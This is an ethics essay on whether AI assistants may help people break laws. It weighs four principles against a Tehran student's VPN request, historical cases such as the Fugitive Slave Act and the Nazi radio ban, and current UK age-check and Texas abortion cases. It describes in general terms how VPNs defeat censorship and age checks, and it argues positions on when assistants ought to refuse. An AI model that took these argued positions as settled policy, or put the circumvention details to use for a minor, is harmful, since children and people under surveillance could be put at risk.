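In Russia, a VPN hides a person's searches from their internet provider, as The Moscow Times (2025) explains, but investigators could treat its use as evidence of intent. Mediazona's *Searched and about to be fined* (2025) describes a man in Kamensk-Uralsky who faced a charge of searching for "extremist" material after his provider reported him to the security service. People who use a VPN can still be charged. TechRadar's *Russia charges teenager for listening to a banned song using a VPN* describes a 19-year-old in Kurgan whom the authorities charged under the same law, even though they said he had used one.

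The VPN itself may be a trap. Recorded Future's *Iran-Nexus TAG-182 Disseminates MarkiRAT Surveillance Tool* describes a fake product called Pis2ray VPN, which its makers promoted on Instagram to Persian speakers around the time Iran cut its international connection. It installed surveillance software. Recorded Future, a security company, connects the makers to a group of pro-government hackers but can't say which agency, if any, they work for. According to TechRadar's *Beware*, another security firm, Lookout, found Iran-linked spyware in apps named EarthVPN and ComodoVPN. The spyware can copy files and WhatsApp data from the phone. Russia has a more open version of the same idea, a proposal for a government-run VPN, which is the subject of Eckel's *Russia Wants To Build a State-Run VPN. What Could Go Wrong?*

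A seller who isn't a spy may still be a poor choice. Chinese airports are underground businesses that collect phone numbers or email addresses and often take payment through Alipay or WeChat Pay, which the government monitors. Many also censor. Of the 15 airports that Habib and colleagues tested, 12 blocked sites of the banned Falun Gong movement and nine blocked overseas news outlets, so a customer might pay to get past the firewall and still be unable to read foreign news. Large commercial VPNs have weaknesses too. In *Invisible Adversaries*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found ways for someone on the same VPN server to take over another customer's connection or send it to a false address, and tested the attacks on nine major providers.

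Even a working, trustworthy VPN can reveal that somebody is using it. The messages that Amnesty International describes cited IP addresses and VPN use. In Russia, apps on the user's own phone often detect the VPN. RKS Global tested 30 popular apps, and The Insider's *22 из 30 самых популярных российских приложений для Android следят* reports that 19 of them reported VPN use to their own servers and that Yandex's browser also looked for Tor. In a later test, seven could list every VPN app on the phone, according to The Geek's *30 популярных российских Android-приложений теперь распознают VPN*. Better encryption doesn't stop an app already on the phone from detecting a VPN. Some Russians carry a second phone, including a Moscow interior designer in The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026).

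### Refusing, helping silently and helping with a warning

Refusing to help the student because of these dangers assumes that she can't judge the risk for herself, or that the company may judge it for her. Mill considered the similar case of a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is certain to collapse and there is no time for a warning, he thought, a bystander may pull the person back, because nobody wants to fall into the river. If there is only a danger of collapse, the bystander should warn the person and let them choose. The student's risk is also uncertain, since most Iranians use VPNs and the great majority of them have evidently not gone to prison for it.

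Refusal also does little to protect her. She will probably look for a VPN elsewhere, possibly on Instagram, where the makers of Pis2ray were advertising.

The assistant could instead explain VPNs without mentioning the danger. This respects her choice if she already knows the danger. She may well know more than the assistant about how the police in Tehran behave, but she is much less likely to know that a particular app contains spyware, or that a VPN hides what she reads but not her use of it. If the assistant knows this and leaves it out, she can't be said to have accepted the risk.

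Helping her and stating the risks is the best of the three responses. It assumes that she can decide for herself but may lack some of the facts. Miaan Group's *Iran's Cyber Threat Intelligence From Massacre to War* (2026) provides some evidence that a warning can protect people. The group, which runs a digital security helpdesk for Iranians, concluded that arrests over Starlink resulted mainly from lapses in basic communication security, not advanced tracking. If the same is true of VPNs, advice about whom to tell may protect her better than a more sophisticated tool.

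A bad warning can do harm, however. An assistant that tells a user in Moscow that VPNs are illegal there may scare him away from something lawful, which is what the censor wants. "This may be illegal in your country" is nearly useless to someone who has just said so. The student needs a warning of perhaps three sentences, saying that officials have threatened VPN users with prosecution although the decree sets no penalty, that she should avoid apps advertised on social media, and that her provider may notice she is using a VPN even if it can't see what she reads. An assistant should be more cautious if the user appears to be a child, since the case for leaving the choice to the user depends on the user being able to weigh the danger.

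### Costs that are indirect, small or deserved

Danger to the student can spread to other people. If she installs a fake VPN that contains spyware, it may copy her friends' messages as well as her own. Amnesty International reports that a man in Tehran died in custody after the authorities arrested him for asking about his brother, whom they had detained over an alleged Starlink terminal. A strict reading of the low-harm principle might therefore rule out helping anyone whose family the state could punish.

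That reading would reward cruelty, because a government could make any act harmful by threatening the relatives of whoever commits it. The principle works better if it counts only the harm the act itself does and treats retaliation as a danger to warn about. But this means separating the student's responsibility from the government's, which is the kind of moral judgement the principle was supposed to avoid.

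One passenger who dodges a fare on a half-empty train costs the railway almost nothing, but a company's assistant answers millions of people. The company should therefore ask what would happen if everyone who wanted such help received it. The table applies this test, with a tenant's rent as an example of a cost that someone may deserve.

| Illegal act | Cost of one act to others | Cost if everyone who wants to does it | Result |
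| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a blocked newspaper | None | None | May help |
| Dodging a train fare | Almost none | The railway loses income, and other passengers or taxpayers pay | Refuses |
| Forging a repeat prescription for one's own inhaler | Small | Pharmacists can no longer trust prescriptions | Refuses |
| Withholding rent, where the law forbids it, from a landlord who won't repair the heating | The landlord loses rent | Many landlords lose rent, some of them deservedly | Unclear |

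The student's request easily passes the test of harm to others, because even if every Iranian read the foreign press, only the officials who oppose it would be worse off. Their wish to control what she reads can't count as an interest that she harms. If it did, officials could justify any ban by saying they wanted it.

The tenant's case is harder. The landlord loses money that he needs and may not be able to recover, so if every loss counts as harm under the principle, the assistant has to refuse. It would also have to refuse to help protesters who drive away a shop's customers. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm more narrowly, counting a loss as harm only if it also wrongs the person who suffers it. The assistant could then help the tenant if the landlord had no right to full rent for a freezing flat. But to decide that, it would have to judge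 what landlords owe their tenants and whether a law that makes the tenant pay in full is fair.

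## What each principle would have permitted in the past

Decent people still disagree about what a landlord may charge for a freezing flat, so the tenant's case is a poor test of a principle. Some older cases are better tests, because hardly anyone now defends the laws people broke. A principle that would have ruled out helping those people is flawed.

Suppose AI assistants had existed since 1851, and five people had each asked one for practical help with breaking a law that most people now condemn. As a control case, a sixth person asks for help defying a court order that deserved obedience. An American company makes the assistant in every case, although a British or German company would sometimes have reached a different answer. A principle might also permit help that the company would have refused at the time, since its managers would have lived under the same laws and shared many of the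 same opinions.

### A Bostonian in 1851

A man in Boston is hiding a woman who has escaped from slavery in Virginia, and he asks an AI assistant how to get her to Canada. He is already breaking the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. Under its seventh section, anyone who hid an escaping person or helped her "directly or indirectly" faced a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in prison (extract published by Hanover College). The helper also owed the slaveholder $1,000 in damages for each person lost (National Constitution Center extract). The ban on helping "directly or indirectly" would also cover the assistant's advice.

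Many Bostonians helped anyway. The city's Vigilance Committee had more than two hundred members and gave hundreds of people shelter, clothing, money and passage during the 1850s, according to the National Park Service's *The 1850 Boston Vigilance Committee*. In February 1851 a deputy marshal and his men arrested Shadrach Minkins, a waiter who had escaped from Norfolk, Virginia. Later that day committee members led by Lewis Hayden freed him from custody, as the historian Matthew Pinsker recounts.

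Hayden then drove Minkins by night to the home of Ann and Francis Bigelow in Concord. Francis Bigelow took Minkins to the next stop, and Minkins reached Canada. The authorities arrested Hayden and seven others, but the jury in Hayden's trial could not agree. According to the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth, Francis Bigelow was one of the jurors, which became known thirty years later.

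### A nurse in 1914

A nurse in New York asks how to distribute advice on contraception to the poor women she treats. The federal Comstock Act of 1873 banned such advice from the mail. Dennett (1926), in *Birth Control Laws*, pointed out that a mother who posted a pamphlet to her married daughter risked five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. Under New York's own law, quoted in Vullo (2021), *People v. Sanger and the Birth of Family Planning Clinics in America*, anyone who told a woman where or how to get contraceptives faced ten days to a year in jail, a fine of at least $50, or both. Doctors had a partial exemption.

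Neither law forbade a couple to use contraception. Dennett, who campaigned for repeal, said that controlling parenthood was legal but learning how to do it was a crime. Russia's rules on VPNs are odd in the same way, since people may use a VPN but may not promote one.

In August 1914 the authorities charged Margaret Sanger, a nurse, with four offences over her magazine *The Woman Rebel*, with a maximum sentence of 45 years, according to the Free Speech Center. While awaiting trial she wrote *Family Limitation*, a pamphlet that describes six methods of contraception, according to Arizona State University's *"Family Limitations" (1914), by Margaret Higgins Sanger*. Then she fled to Europe on a false passport. One of Comstock's agents, pretending to be a poor father who needed help, got a copy of the pamphlet from her husband, who spent 30 days in jail. DocsTeach's *Indictment of Margaret H.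 Sanger* says prosecutors eventually dropped the magazine case because she had so much public support.

In 1916 Sanger opened a clinic in Brooklyn that advised 464 clients in ten days before the police closed it. The state's highest court upheld her conviction but ruled that doctors could prescribe contraception to cure or prevent disease, and later clinics relied on that decision.

### A marcher in India in 1930

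A man walking to the coast with Mohandas Gandhi asks how to make salt from seawater. The British government of India controlled the manufacture of salt and taxed it. The penalty for making it privately is usually given as up to six months in prison, a fine of up to 500 rupees, or both.

Gandhi wrote to the viceroy in advance to say what he would do. He then walked about 240 miles to Dandi and, on 6 April, picked up a lump of natural salt from the shore. Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, recalled in his autobiography that he and his colleagues knew very little about making salt, so they read up on it and issued leaflets with directions. The first salt they made was barely edible. The authorities jailed some 60,000 people before the end of the year.

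This was civil disobedience in Rawls's sense, which makes it the case least like the student's hidden VPN.

### A German in 1940

A man in Berlin asks what kind of radio he needs to hear the BBC's German service. A decree of 1 September 1939, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Verordnung über „außerordentliche Rundfunkmaßnahmen“ (September 1939)*, prohibited deliberate listening to any foreign station. Listeners faced hard imprisonment, or ordinary prison in lighter cases, and lost their radios. Anyone who passed on foreign news that might weaken the nation's resistance also faced hard imprisonment, or death in especially serious cases. The Gestapo made about 2,200 arrests in the first ten months.

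Hensle studied the court files from southern Baden, in south-west Germany, in *Strafurteilen zum Trotz, sein Ohr dem Ausland geliehen*. The Gestapo decided which cases went to court and seems to have passed on at most a fifth to a half of the listeners it caught. Many of the others received only a warning, a short detention or the confiscation of their radio, but the Gestapo could also send people straight to a concentration camp. Courts across Germany convicted several thousand people during the war. British estimates put the BBC's German audience at one to three million.

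Of the six cases, this is by far the closest to the student in Tehran. The radio, like a VPN, was an ordinary product that most owners also used for lawful purposes. The state backed up its ban with technical measures, jamming the BBC and selling a cheap set with a short range. People listened in private and hoped nobody would find out, and few meant it as a protest. Hensle found that the accused included committed opponents of the regime, Nazi Party members, and many people who simply wanted to compare German war reports with foreign ones.

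In 1941 the Nazi Party had its local wardens hand out cards to fit behind radio tuning knobs, warning that listening to foreign stations was a crime against national security. The Munich branch of the SS security service worried that some people would learn from the cards that they could hear such stations. Iranian officials now send similar warnings by text message.

The cases differ most in the law. The German decree was a clear statute with heavy penalties, whereas Iran's decree on VPNs has no penalty. They also differ in how people might be caught. About half of the cases before the special court in Freiburg began with an informer, often a neighbour or relative with a grudge, while a VPN user's own internet provider may detect her.

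### Students in 1960 and a parent in 1958

On 1 February 1960, four Black students sat down at the whites-only lunch counter of a Woolworth's store in Greensboro, North Carolina, and stayed when the staff refused to serve them. In this hypothetical case, students in another Southern city ask the assistant how to organise a similar sit-in. Police usually charged such protesters with trespass or disorderly conduct. In Nashville, they arrested about 80 students one day that February. The court fined the students $50 each, and many chose jail over paying.

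James Lawson, a divinity student, advised the Nashville students and ran workshops in which they practised sitting still while others insulted and shoved them. Vanderbilt University expelled him for his part in the sit-in campaign. In 1964, after Congress had banned segregation in restaurants, the Supreme Court threw out sit-in convictions that were still under appeal.

The control case is a white parent in Virginia in 1958. A federal court has ordered his child's school to admit Black pupils, and he asks how he and his neighbours can keep them out. He adds that federal judges have no right to run Virginia's schools. Anyone who obstructed such an order risked punishment for contempt of court. In 1956 a judge in Tennessee had sentenced the segregationist John Kasper to a year in prison for doing so.

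This parent had more powerful helpers than any of the other five. About a hundred members of Congress had signed a 1956 statement calling the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools an abuse of judicial power. Virginia's governor closed several schools in 1958 to avoid integrating them.

### The verdicts

The table shows what each principle would have permitted if the company had known what people know now and recognised the rights that states recognise now.

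| Request | Foreign-law principle, American company | Human-rights principle | Unjust-law principle | Low-harm principle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting a person escaping slavery to Canada, 1851 | Refuses | May help | May help | Depends on whether the slaveholder's loss counts |
| Distributing contraceptive advice, 1914 | Refuses | May help | May help | May help |
| Making untaxed salt, 1930 | Unclear | Unclear | May help | Probably refuses |
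| Hearing the BBC in Germany, 1940 | May help | May help | May help | May help |
| Organising a sit-in, 1960 | Refuses | May help | May help | Depends on whether the shop's loss counts |
| Defying a school desegregation order, 1958 (control) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Only the German gets help under all four principles. Anyone who tested only censorship cases would therefore greatly overestimate how much the principles agree.

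### Help from abroad

The American company has to refuse the Bostonian, the nurse and the students because its own country's courts enforced the laws they wanted to break. This applies even to a company in Boston. Massachusetts had forbidden its officials in 1843 to help capture people under an earlier version of the Fugitive Slave Act, but federal marshals and courts enforced the later Act there, and federal law prevails over state law.

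A British company could have helped the Bostonian. Britain had abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, and its 1842 extradition treaty with the United States did not cover people whose only offence was escaping. The company could probably have helped the nurse too. Dennett describes the United States as the only country that classed contraceptive information with criminal indecency, and Sanger did her research in Europe. The company would have had to refuse the Indian marcher, because he was breaking British law.

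Under this principle, a South African company could have helped the white parent in 1958, because its government imposed segregation on South African schools and had no reason to respect an American order to desegregate. So the table's correct verdict on the control case depends on the company being American. The principle tends to fail people when the injustice is their own country's and their assistant was made there too.

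Two cells in that column are less certain than the others. The United States was neutral in 1940 and had no programme to help Germans listen to the BBC, but the German decree had no force in American law, so an American assistant could have explained radios. The salt tax is harder to judge because, although American courts did not collect foreign taxes, the US government accepted British rule in India, and a company might expect its own country to respect a friendly government's ordinary tax.

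### Rights that nobody had recognised yet

Most of these people had no internationally recognised right to cite. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration only in 1948, and the Covenant later. In 1851 the Bostonian could not have cited a treaty that gave the woman in his house a right to freedom. Chief Justice Marshall had held in *The Antelope* that the slave trade did not violate the law of nations.

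The principle does much better when applied with today's rights. The Covenant bans slavery, and no state may suspend that ban. The nurse could rely on the freedom to give and receive information, and on a right to decide the number and spacing of one's children, which a United Nations conference in Tehran proclaimed in 1968. The students could rely on a 1965 convention against racial discrimination that explicitly covers restaurants and cafés. In 1960 they could already have cited the Universal Declaration, though it was not binding.

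A wartime ban on reports of troop movements might pass the test of necessity, but Germany's ban on listening to foreign radio was far too broad. Hensle reports that it applied to Swiss and Italian stations, though Italy was Germany's ally, and even to music. One woman got eight months in prison although the court believed she had only wanted to listen to music.

The salt marcher's claim is the weakest. No treaty gives people a right to untaxed salt. The Covenant does give peoples a right to self-determination and citizens a right to take part in public affairs, and British rule in India was hard to reconcile with either. But if the lack of a vote justified breaking the salt law, it would justify breaking every other tax law in India. A defender of the march would do better to argue that the government had no right to rule, which is a different principle.

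Treaties usually recognize a right only after people have won the argument for it, and people such as Sanger and the Greensboro students helped to win those arguments. A company that waited for a treaty before helping would have been too late for them and could have helped only later generations.

### What the slaveholder, the shop and the treasury lost

The low-harm principle is hard to apply when the help makes somebody lose money. A slaveholder whose captive reached Canada lost a person he could have sold for hundreds of dollars. If every loss counts as harm, the assistant has to refuse the Bostonian, which is a dreadful result. Feinberg's narrower definition avoids this result because it counts only losses that wrong someone, and the slaveholder is not wronged, since nobody can rightfully own another person. But Americans in 1851 disagreed about that, so a company that counted harms to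 avoid the argument over slavery would first have had to take a side in it.

In Greensboro, the Woolworth's store is said to have lost about $200,000 in business before it agreed to serve Black customers at its lunch counter. The students could answer that they had offered to pay for lunch and the manager had refused their money, though he sold them toothpaste at another counter. But the organisers were counting on the protests to drive customers away. Whether the loss wronged the owner depends on whether he had a right to choose his customers by race. The law in much of the South gave him that right in 1960 and Congress took it away in 1964, but the same protest would have been just as harmful in either year.

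One pan of homemade salt cost the Indian government almost nothing, but if everyone had made their own, it would have lost a tax that brought in about 8% of its revenue. An assistant that refuses to help fare-dodgers because of the harm if everyone did the same should, by that test, also refuse to help the salt marchers. The marchers would hardly have disputed the figures, because they wanted the government to lose the money. They argued that it had no right to the money, and the amount of harm alone can't show whether they were correct.

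The nurse's case is simpler, although her opponents did allege harm. The judge who sentenced Sanger's husband complained that the community suffered from a lack of children. By that reasoning, a couple who abstain from sex also harm the community. The real danger was to women who could not get advice from doctors. Vullo reports that they used household products, which often caused burns and infections. Accurate advice would have prevented some of this harm, while an assistant that repeated folk remedies would have made it worse.

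For the German, the danger was being found out. The best precedent for a useful warning comes from the BBC, which repeatedly told its listeners to be careful. One careless listener, a widow in Überlingen, played the London news so loudly that people could hear it in the street, and clapped, until somebody reported her. An assistant that explained radios to the man in Berlin should also have warned him about thin walls and about repeating the news. The Freiburg court's sentences averaged less than a year for listening in minor cases and more than a year and a half for people who had passed the news on. By the end of the war, a court in Berlin was treating a man who listened with his wife in the room as having spread the news.

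### The parent who calls federal authority illegitimate

The unjust-law principle permits help in all five cases and rules it out in the control case, a better record than any other principle has. The salt marcher's case is the only one of the five in which who made the law matters more than what the law says. A modest tax on salt is not seriously unjust in itself, even if it falls mainly on the poor. But most Indians had no say in it, and in 1923 the viceroy had doubled it against the wishes of the partly elected assembly.

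The white parent makes the same kind of claim. He might say that nobody elected the federal judges, just as nobody elected Iran's Supreme Council of Cyberspace, and that most of the white voters in his county oppose them. Under the principle's original wording, he only needs to win the argument about the judges' authority.

The parent should lose that argument, because an elected president had nominated the justices and an elected Senate had confirmed them. The parent could vote for president and senators, appeal, and campaign to amend the Constitution. Many Black parents in Virginia could not vote, because the state charged a poll tax and used other devices to keep them off the rolls. By King's test, it was the segregation laws that a powerful group had imposed on people who had no say.

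Even if he won it, the narrower principle would not help him, just as it does not help a burglar in Tehran, because the Black pupils would still have a claim to be in the classroom. Nobody has a comparable claim against the woman in Boston or the man with the radio.

Under the low-harm principle, the details of his plan matter. Only teaching his own child at home would do little harm to the Black pupils, though the child did not choose it. But he has asked how to keep the Black pupils out of the school, which would harm them directly.

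### What a company would have done at the time

An American company in 1851 would almost certainly have refused the Bostonian, whatever its managers thought of slavery. Each answer could have cost $1,000 in fines and another $1,000 in damages, and an assistant answers many people. The managers would also have had little encouragement to take the risk. Discover Concord's *A Midnight Stop on the Underground Railroad* reports that most governors, legislators and clergy went along with the Act, and that the president and the secretary of state had approved the capture of Minkins.

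The nurse would have fared no better. Comstock's agents collected evidence by asking for advice under false names, and a company whose product answered every stranger's question would have been easy to catch. The police used the same method on Sanger's clinic, sending a detective dressed as a washerwoman with a borrowed baby. The staff guessed who she was and pinned her two-dollar donation to the wall with her name on it. They advised her anyway, a risk that a company's lawyers would have been less willing to accept.

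During the 1960 sit-ins, Woolworth's headquarters announced that its stores would follow local custom, which in the South meant segregation. An AI company with customers in every state would probably have chosen a similar policy and told the students to write to the manager instead. It would also have refused the white parent, because he wanted to defy a court. A company that simply obeys the law gives the students and the parent the same answer, as the stricter models in *Blind Refusal* nearly do.

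An American company without a German business could have answered the man in Berlin in 1940 at no risk to itself, and few of its customers at home would have minded. A company with a factory in Germany might have hesitated, as Apple did over its App Store in Russia. He is probably the only one of the five whom an American company would have helped, and helping him would have taken the least courage. American companies are in much the same position with the student in Tehran today, so their help is weak evidence that they are following a principle.

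### Judging without hindsight

The table assumes that the company already knows which laws were unjust. Without that knowledge, the unjust-law principle would have given much worse results. An assistant that helped people break a law only when nearly every informed person would call it unjust would have refused the students. In a 1961 Gallup poll, 57% of Americans thought that sit-ins and similar protests would hurt Black people's chances of integration in the South, and 28% thought they would help. The question was about tactics rather than justice, but a cautious company would have taken the answer into account.

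A model would have had the same trouble as the managers. Researchers have recently trained several language models only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one of them and compares it with others whose training text ends between 1875 and 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) put twelve moral questions to GPT-5.5 and to Talkie, a model trained on English text published before 1930. The topics included contraception, interracial marriage, and women in high political office. The two models gave opposing answers to ten of the twelve questions. Talkie's answer on interracial marriage was "unsuccessful", on the grounds that differences of race are hostile to harmony.

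Older prejudices turn up as readily in other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918. Given a phrase from that period about "the Jewish question", one of them produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness.

Such models are an imperfect guide to public opinion. Yakura and colleagues warn that theirs extrapolates from surviving writing, most of it by literate and well-connected people. On the eight questions with an old Gallup poll to compare, Talkie's answers matched the majority's only five times. The bias toward literate people would have mattered a great deal for the Bostonian. Most enslaved people could not write, and several Southern states had made it a crime to teach them, so a model trained on the books and newspapers of 1850 would have learned far more from slaveholders than from the people they enslaved.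 Nobody seems to have asked one of these models for help with breaking a law. The model from 1913 would be a natural choice for testing the nurse's question.

The standards of the time varied, however. Lewis Hayden, who had escaped from slavery in Kentucky, and the two hundred members of the Vigilance Committee did not need hindsight to condemn the Fugitive Slave Act. A company in 1851 could have asked them, but it would have had difficulty knowing whom to believe, since the slaveholders were just as sure of themselves.

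The warning signs that King's letter suggests would have helped a company tell these cases apart, because it could have checked them without relying on anyone's opinion of what was just. Under the Fugitive Slave Act, a court could not hear testimony from the person whose freedom was at stake. Germany's special courts allowed no appeal, and the one in Freiburg took only 15 minutes to sentence a 20-year-old housemaid to ten months in prison. The viceroy had overruled the Indian assembly. Most Black adults in the Deep South could not vote in 1960, and no woman in New York could vote for the state's legislators in 1914. None of these signs applied to the white parent in Virginia, who could vote and appeal.

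The signs sort all six cases correctly, but this is weak evidence that they work, because King drew up his tests with segregation in mind and the other cases were chosen because everyone knows how they turned out. The signs also flag laws that a company should not help people break. New York's women had no vote on the law against burglary either, but that did not justify helping burglars. A company would still have had to look at what each law did to people, and on contraception it would have found respectable opinion divided. Dennett reports that legislators mostly favoured repeal in private and opposed or evaded it in public, so even a careful survey of their stated views would have misled the company.

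Uncertainty about whether the Act was unjust need not have led to refusal. The woman in Boston stood to gain the rest of her life in freedom, so even a modest suspicion that the Act was unjust could have justified helping her.

Northern defenders of the Act would have answered that helping her could do enormous harm, because they thought defying the Act might break up the Union. Pinsker notes that the rescue of Minkins shocked Southerners, who had expected the North to comply. A company that took the fear of disunion seriously could have judged the harm so great that it refused her even if it was nearly certain that slavery was wrong.

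## Present-day requests that test the exception

AI companies have to answer questions about today's rules on abortion and children's use of the internet without knowing how later generations will judge those rules. American companies also can't dismiss these rules as easily as Iran's decree, because elected legislatures in places where the companies do business made most of them. In the last of the cases below, the companies made the rules themselves.

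### A 15-year-old who wants to get past an age check

A 15-year-old in Leeds asks an assistant how to get past the age check on a pornography site. The technique is the same one the student in Tehran needs. Many sites check ages only where the law requires it and use IP addresses to determine where visitors are, so connecting through a VPN server in another country can avoid the check.

Britain's Online Safety Act has required age checks since July 2025. Sites have to use something stronger than a tick box, such as a payment card or an estimate of age from a photograph of the user's face. The number of daily VPN app users doubled to about 1.5 million after the checks began, then fell to 900,000 by November, according to BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government. It is unclear how many of the new users were children.

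In June 2026 the government announced that it would also ban social media companies from serving anyone under 16. The ban isn't yet in force. Mondaq's *UK Government Commits To Introducing Social Media Restrictions For Children* explains that Parliament has passed an Act obliging ministers to bring in some restriction of this kind. The UK government's *Fact sheet* (2026) promises detailed regulations by the end of the year and a start in spring 2027. The ban is modelled on Australia's, which became law in late 2024, took effect in December 2025 and covers Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, among others.

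In January 2026 the House of Lords also voted, by 207 to 159, to stop companies from providing VPNs to children, which would have meant an age check for every adult who wanted a VPN, according to Biometric Update's *UK proposal for age checks on VPNs*. The government rejected the idea in July. Its *Growing up in the online world* (2026) cites fears that such checks would damage privacy and push children towards riskier services. It promises parents a guide to how VPNs work and leaves open further action if evasion becomes a serious problem.

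About half of American states require age checks for pornography, and the US Supreme Court upheld the Texas version in June 2025. Utah went further in 2026 with a law that explicitly covers VPNs. It counts anyone physically in Utah as visiting a site from Utah, whatever address their VPN shows, and it bars sites with a substantial amount of adult material from encouraging or explaining the use of VPNs to avoid the check. EFF (2026), the digital rights group that supported Engels in his case against Russia, reports that campaigners got a similar provision removed from a Wisconsin bill.

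A federal judge blocked Utah's location rule on 24 September. KUER's *Federal judge blocks Utah's VPN update* (2026) reports that he found a site could avoid liability only by locating its visitors perfectly, which no technology can do. He cited the burden on websites and interstate trade, and did not rule that anyone has a right to avoid an age check. The ban on VPN instructions appears to remain in force, since KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit* describes the order as pausing only the location provisions. That ban resembles Russia's ban on promoting VPNs, but it applies only to adult sites and would not cover an ordinary AI assistant.

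#### Who would be breaking the rule

The 15-year-old in Leeds would commit no offence by getting past the check, because all these laws put the duty on companies. His legal position is closer to that of a VPN user in Moscow than one in Tehran, where using a VPN can itself be an offence.

An assistant that coached the boy might put its own maker in breach of British law, so the company may be in a worse position than he is. The British government says that most of the chatbots children use already fall under the Online Safety Act. The regulator, Ofcom, says on the website of the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, that services should not host or permit content that directs or encourages children to get around age checks. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2025) warned that services promoting VPNs for this purpose could face enforcement. No regulator is known to have applied this to a chatbot's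 answer.

#### The tool, the age and the law

The tool isn't why the two requests deserve different answers. The table changes one factor at a time and shows that age alone isn't the reason either.

| Person asking | Reason for wanting a VPN | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult in Tehran | To read a foreign newspaper | May help, with a warning |
| 15-year-old in Tehran | To read a foreign newspaper | May help, with more care about the danger |
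| Adult in Leeds | To avoid sending a pornography site a photograph of his face | May help |
| 15-year-old in Leeds | To use café wifi safely | May help |
| 15-year-old in Leeds | To reach a pornography site | Refuses |
| 15-year-old in Leeds, after spring 2027 | To open an Instagram account | Probably refuses, on weaker grounds |

The boy's age matters because the law aims to protect people of his age from this material. That aim would not justify keeping him from a newspaper. Biometric Update's *UK won’t ban VPNs, puts onus on platforms* quotes Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, as saying that VPNs "have legitimate privacy and security uses". An assistant that refused every teenager who mentioned a VPN would be stricter than the British government.

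Of the four principles, the low-harm principle separates the two cases most directly, because Mill explicitly excluded children from his argument. The evidence of harm is suggestive. BMG Research found that 51% of children who had got past an age check had then seen at least one type of harmful content. The figure was 64% for those who had ever used a VPN and 43% for those who hadn't, but children who install VPNs may also be more likely to seek out harmful content.

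The unjust-law principle leads to the same answer, though one of its warning signs is unreliable for laws about children. King thought a law unjust if the people it bound had no vote in making it, and no 15-year-old had a vote on the Online Safety Act. By that test, every law about children would be suspect, including compulsory schooling. It makes more sense to ask whether their parents could vote and whether the government listened to them. More than 116,000 people, including children, answered the British consultation, and nine in ten of the parents who responded supported a ban on social media for under-16s.

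Under the human-rights principle, an age check for pornography probably passes the test of necessity, since the Covenant also gives children a right to protection. A ban on social media is harder to defend. The British government points out that under-16s will still be able to read the news and message their friends, but YouTube and X carry much political argument that appears nowhere else, and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children their own freedom to seek information. Australians, unlike Iranians, can challenge such a ban in court. Two 15-year-olds took Australia's ban to its High Court in November 2025, arguing that it burdens political communication.

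The foreign-law principle handles these requests badly because it can treat two boys differently when they want the same thing and it is equally bad for both. An American assistant would have to refuse a 15-year-old in Salt Lake City because the law there is American, but it might help one in Leeds if the US government decided that British online safety rules were censorship.

A refusal will not keep many children out of age-restricted services. Half of the children who had got past a check learned how from friends, and the most common method was to pretend to be someone else, often by giving a false date of birth. Only 7% of all children aged 11 to 17 said they used a VPN to reach such services. In some questions, the researchers referred to "settings or tools" that change a child's apparent location, to avoid teaching the method to children who didn't know it. An assistant can take similar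 care by telling the boy why the check exists and what a VPN does for his privacy, without explaining how to beat the check.

### A woman in Texas who asks about abortion pills

A woman in Texas who is seven weeks pregnant asks an assistant how to get abortion pills by post. Texas bans nearly all abortions, as about a dozen states did at the end of 2025. States have been able to do this since 2022, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion. At the end of 2025, federal rules allowed doctors to prescribe the pills (mifepristone and misoprostol) online and pharmacies to send them by post. Louisiana had sued that October to end delivery by post, so the rules may have changed.

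At the end of 2025, eight states, including New York and California, had shield laws protecting doctors who send abortion pills into states that ban abortion. Under these laws, state officials generally refuse to help with another state's investigation or extradition request. The best-known case concerns Margaret Carpenter, a New York doctor. Louisiana charged her with a crime, and a Texas court ordered her to pay more than $100,000. New York's governor refused to extradite her, and a county clerk refused to register the Texas judgment.

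Texas responded with a law, in force since December 2025, that lets private citizens sue for at least $100,000 anyone who makes, mails or supplies abortion pills, but not the woman who takes them. Most state bans similarly punish whoever provides an abortion and not the patient, so an adviser again faces more legal risk than the person who asks.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often current assistants help women in her position. McMahon and McMahon (2024), in *Automating Untruths*, asked ChatGPT about the medical facts. It described abortion with pills as safe under a clinician's care but as dangerous when a woman manages it herself, which the researchers considered misinformation. That was an early model, and they did not ask it where to get the pills. The tests in *Blind Refusal* don't provide that count either, because they left out disputed laws like this one.

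#### What the two sides believe

Most supporters of the Texas ban believe that an embryo or foetus is a human being with a right to life. On this view, the pills kill someone who can't object, and a law against the pills is like other laws against killing. Many also judge a society's decency by how it treats its weakest members.

Most people who oppose the ban believe that a woman has a right to decide what happens in her own body. They think the state is forcing her to go through months of pregnancy and a birth that may injure her, for the sake of something that either isn't yet a person or doesn't have a strong enough claim on her body to justify this. Many people take a position in between, and think the foetus's claims grow stronger as the pregnancy goes on.

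Iran's censors have no comparable argument, because hardly anyone believes that a student causes a death by reading a newspaper. The censors say instead that foreign news corrupts morals or helps spies.

#### Why the principles don't settle it

Under the low-harm principle, the answer depends on whether the act harms anyone else, which is what the two sides of the abortion debate dispute. A company can't say whether abortion pills harm anyone else without first deciding whether the foetus counts.

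The unjust-law principle has the same problem. If the company acts only on obvious injustice, it can't help people get around the Texas ban, since elected legislators passed it and informed people defend it. But under the same limit, it would have refused to help the students in Greensboro in 1960. Each side in the abortion dispute can claim to be recognizing an injustice early, and both compare their cause to the fight against slavery. Requiring more or less certainty doesn't help much, because the help would do great good on one view and great harm on the other.

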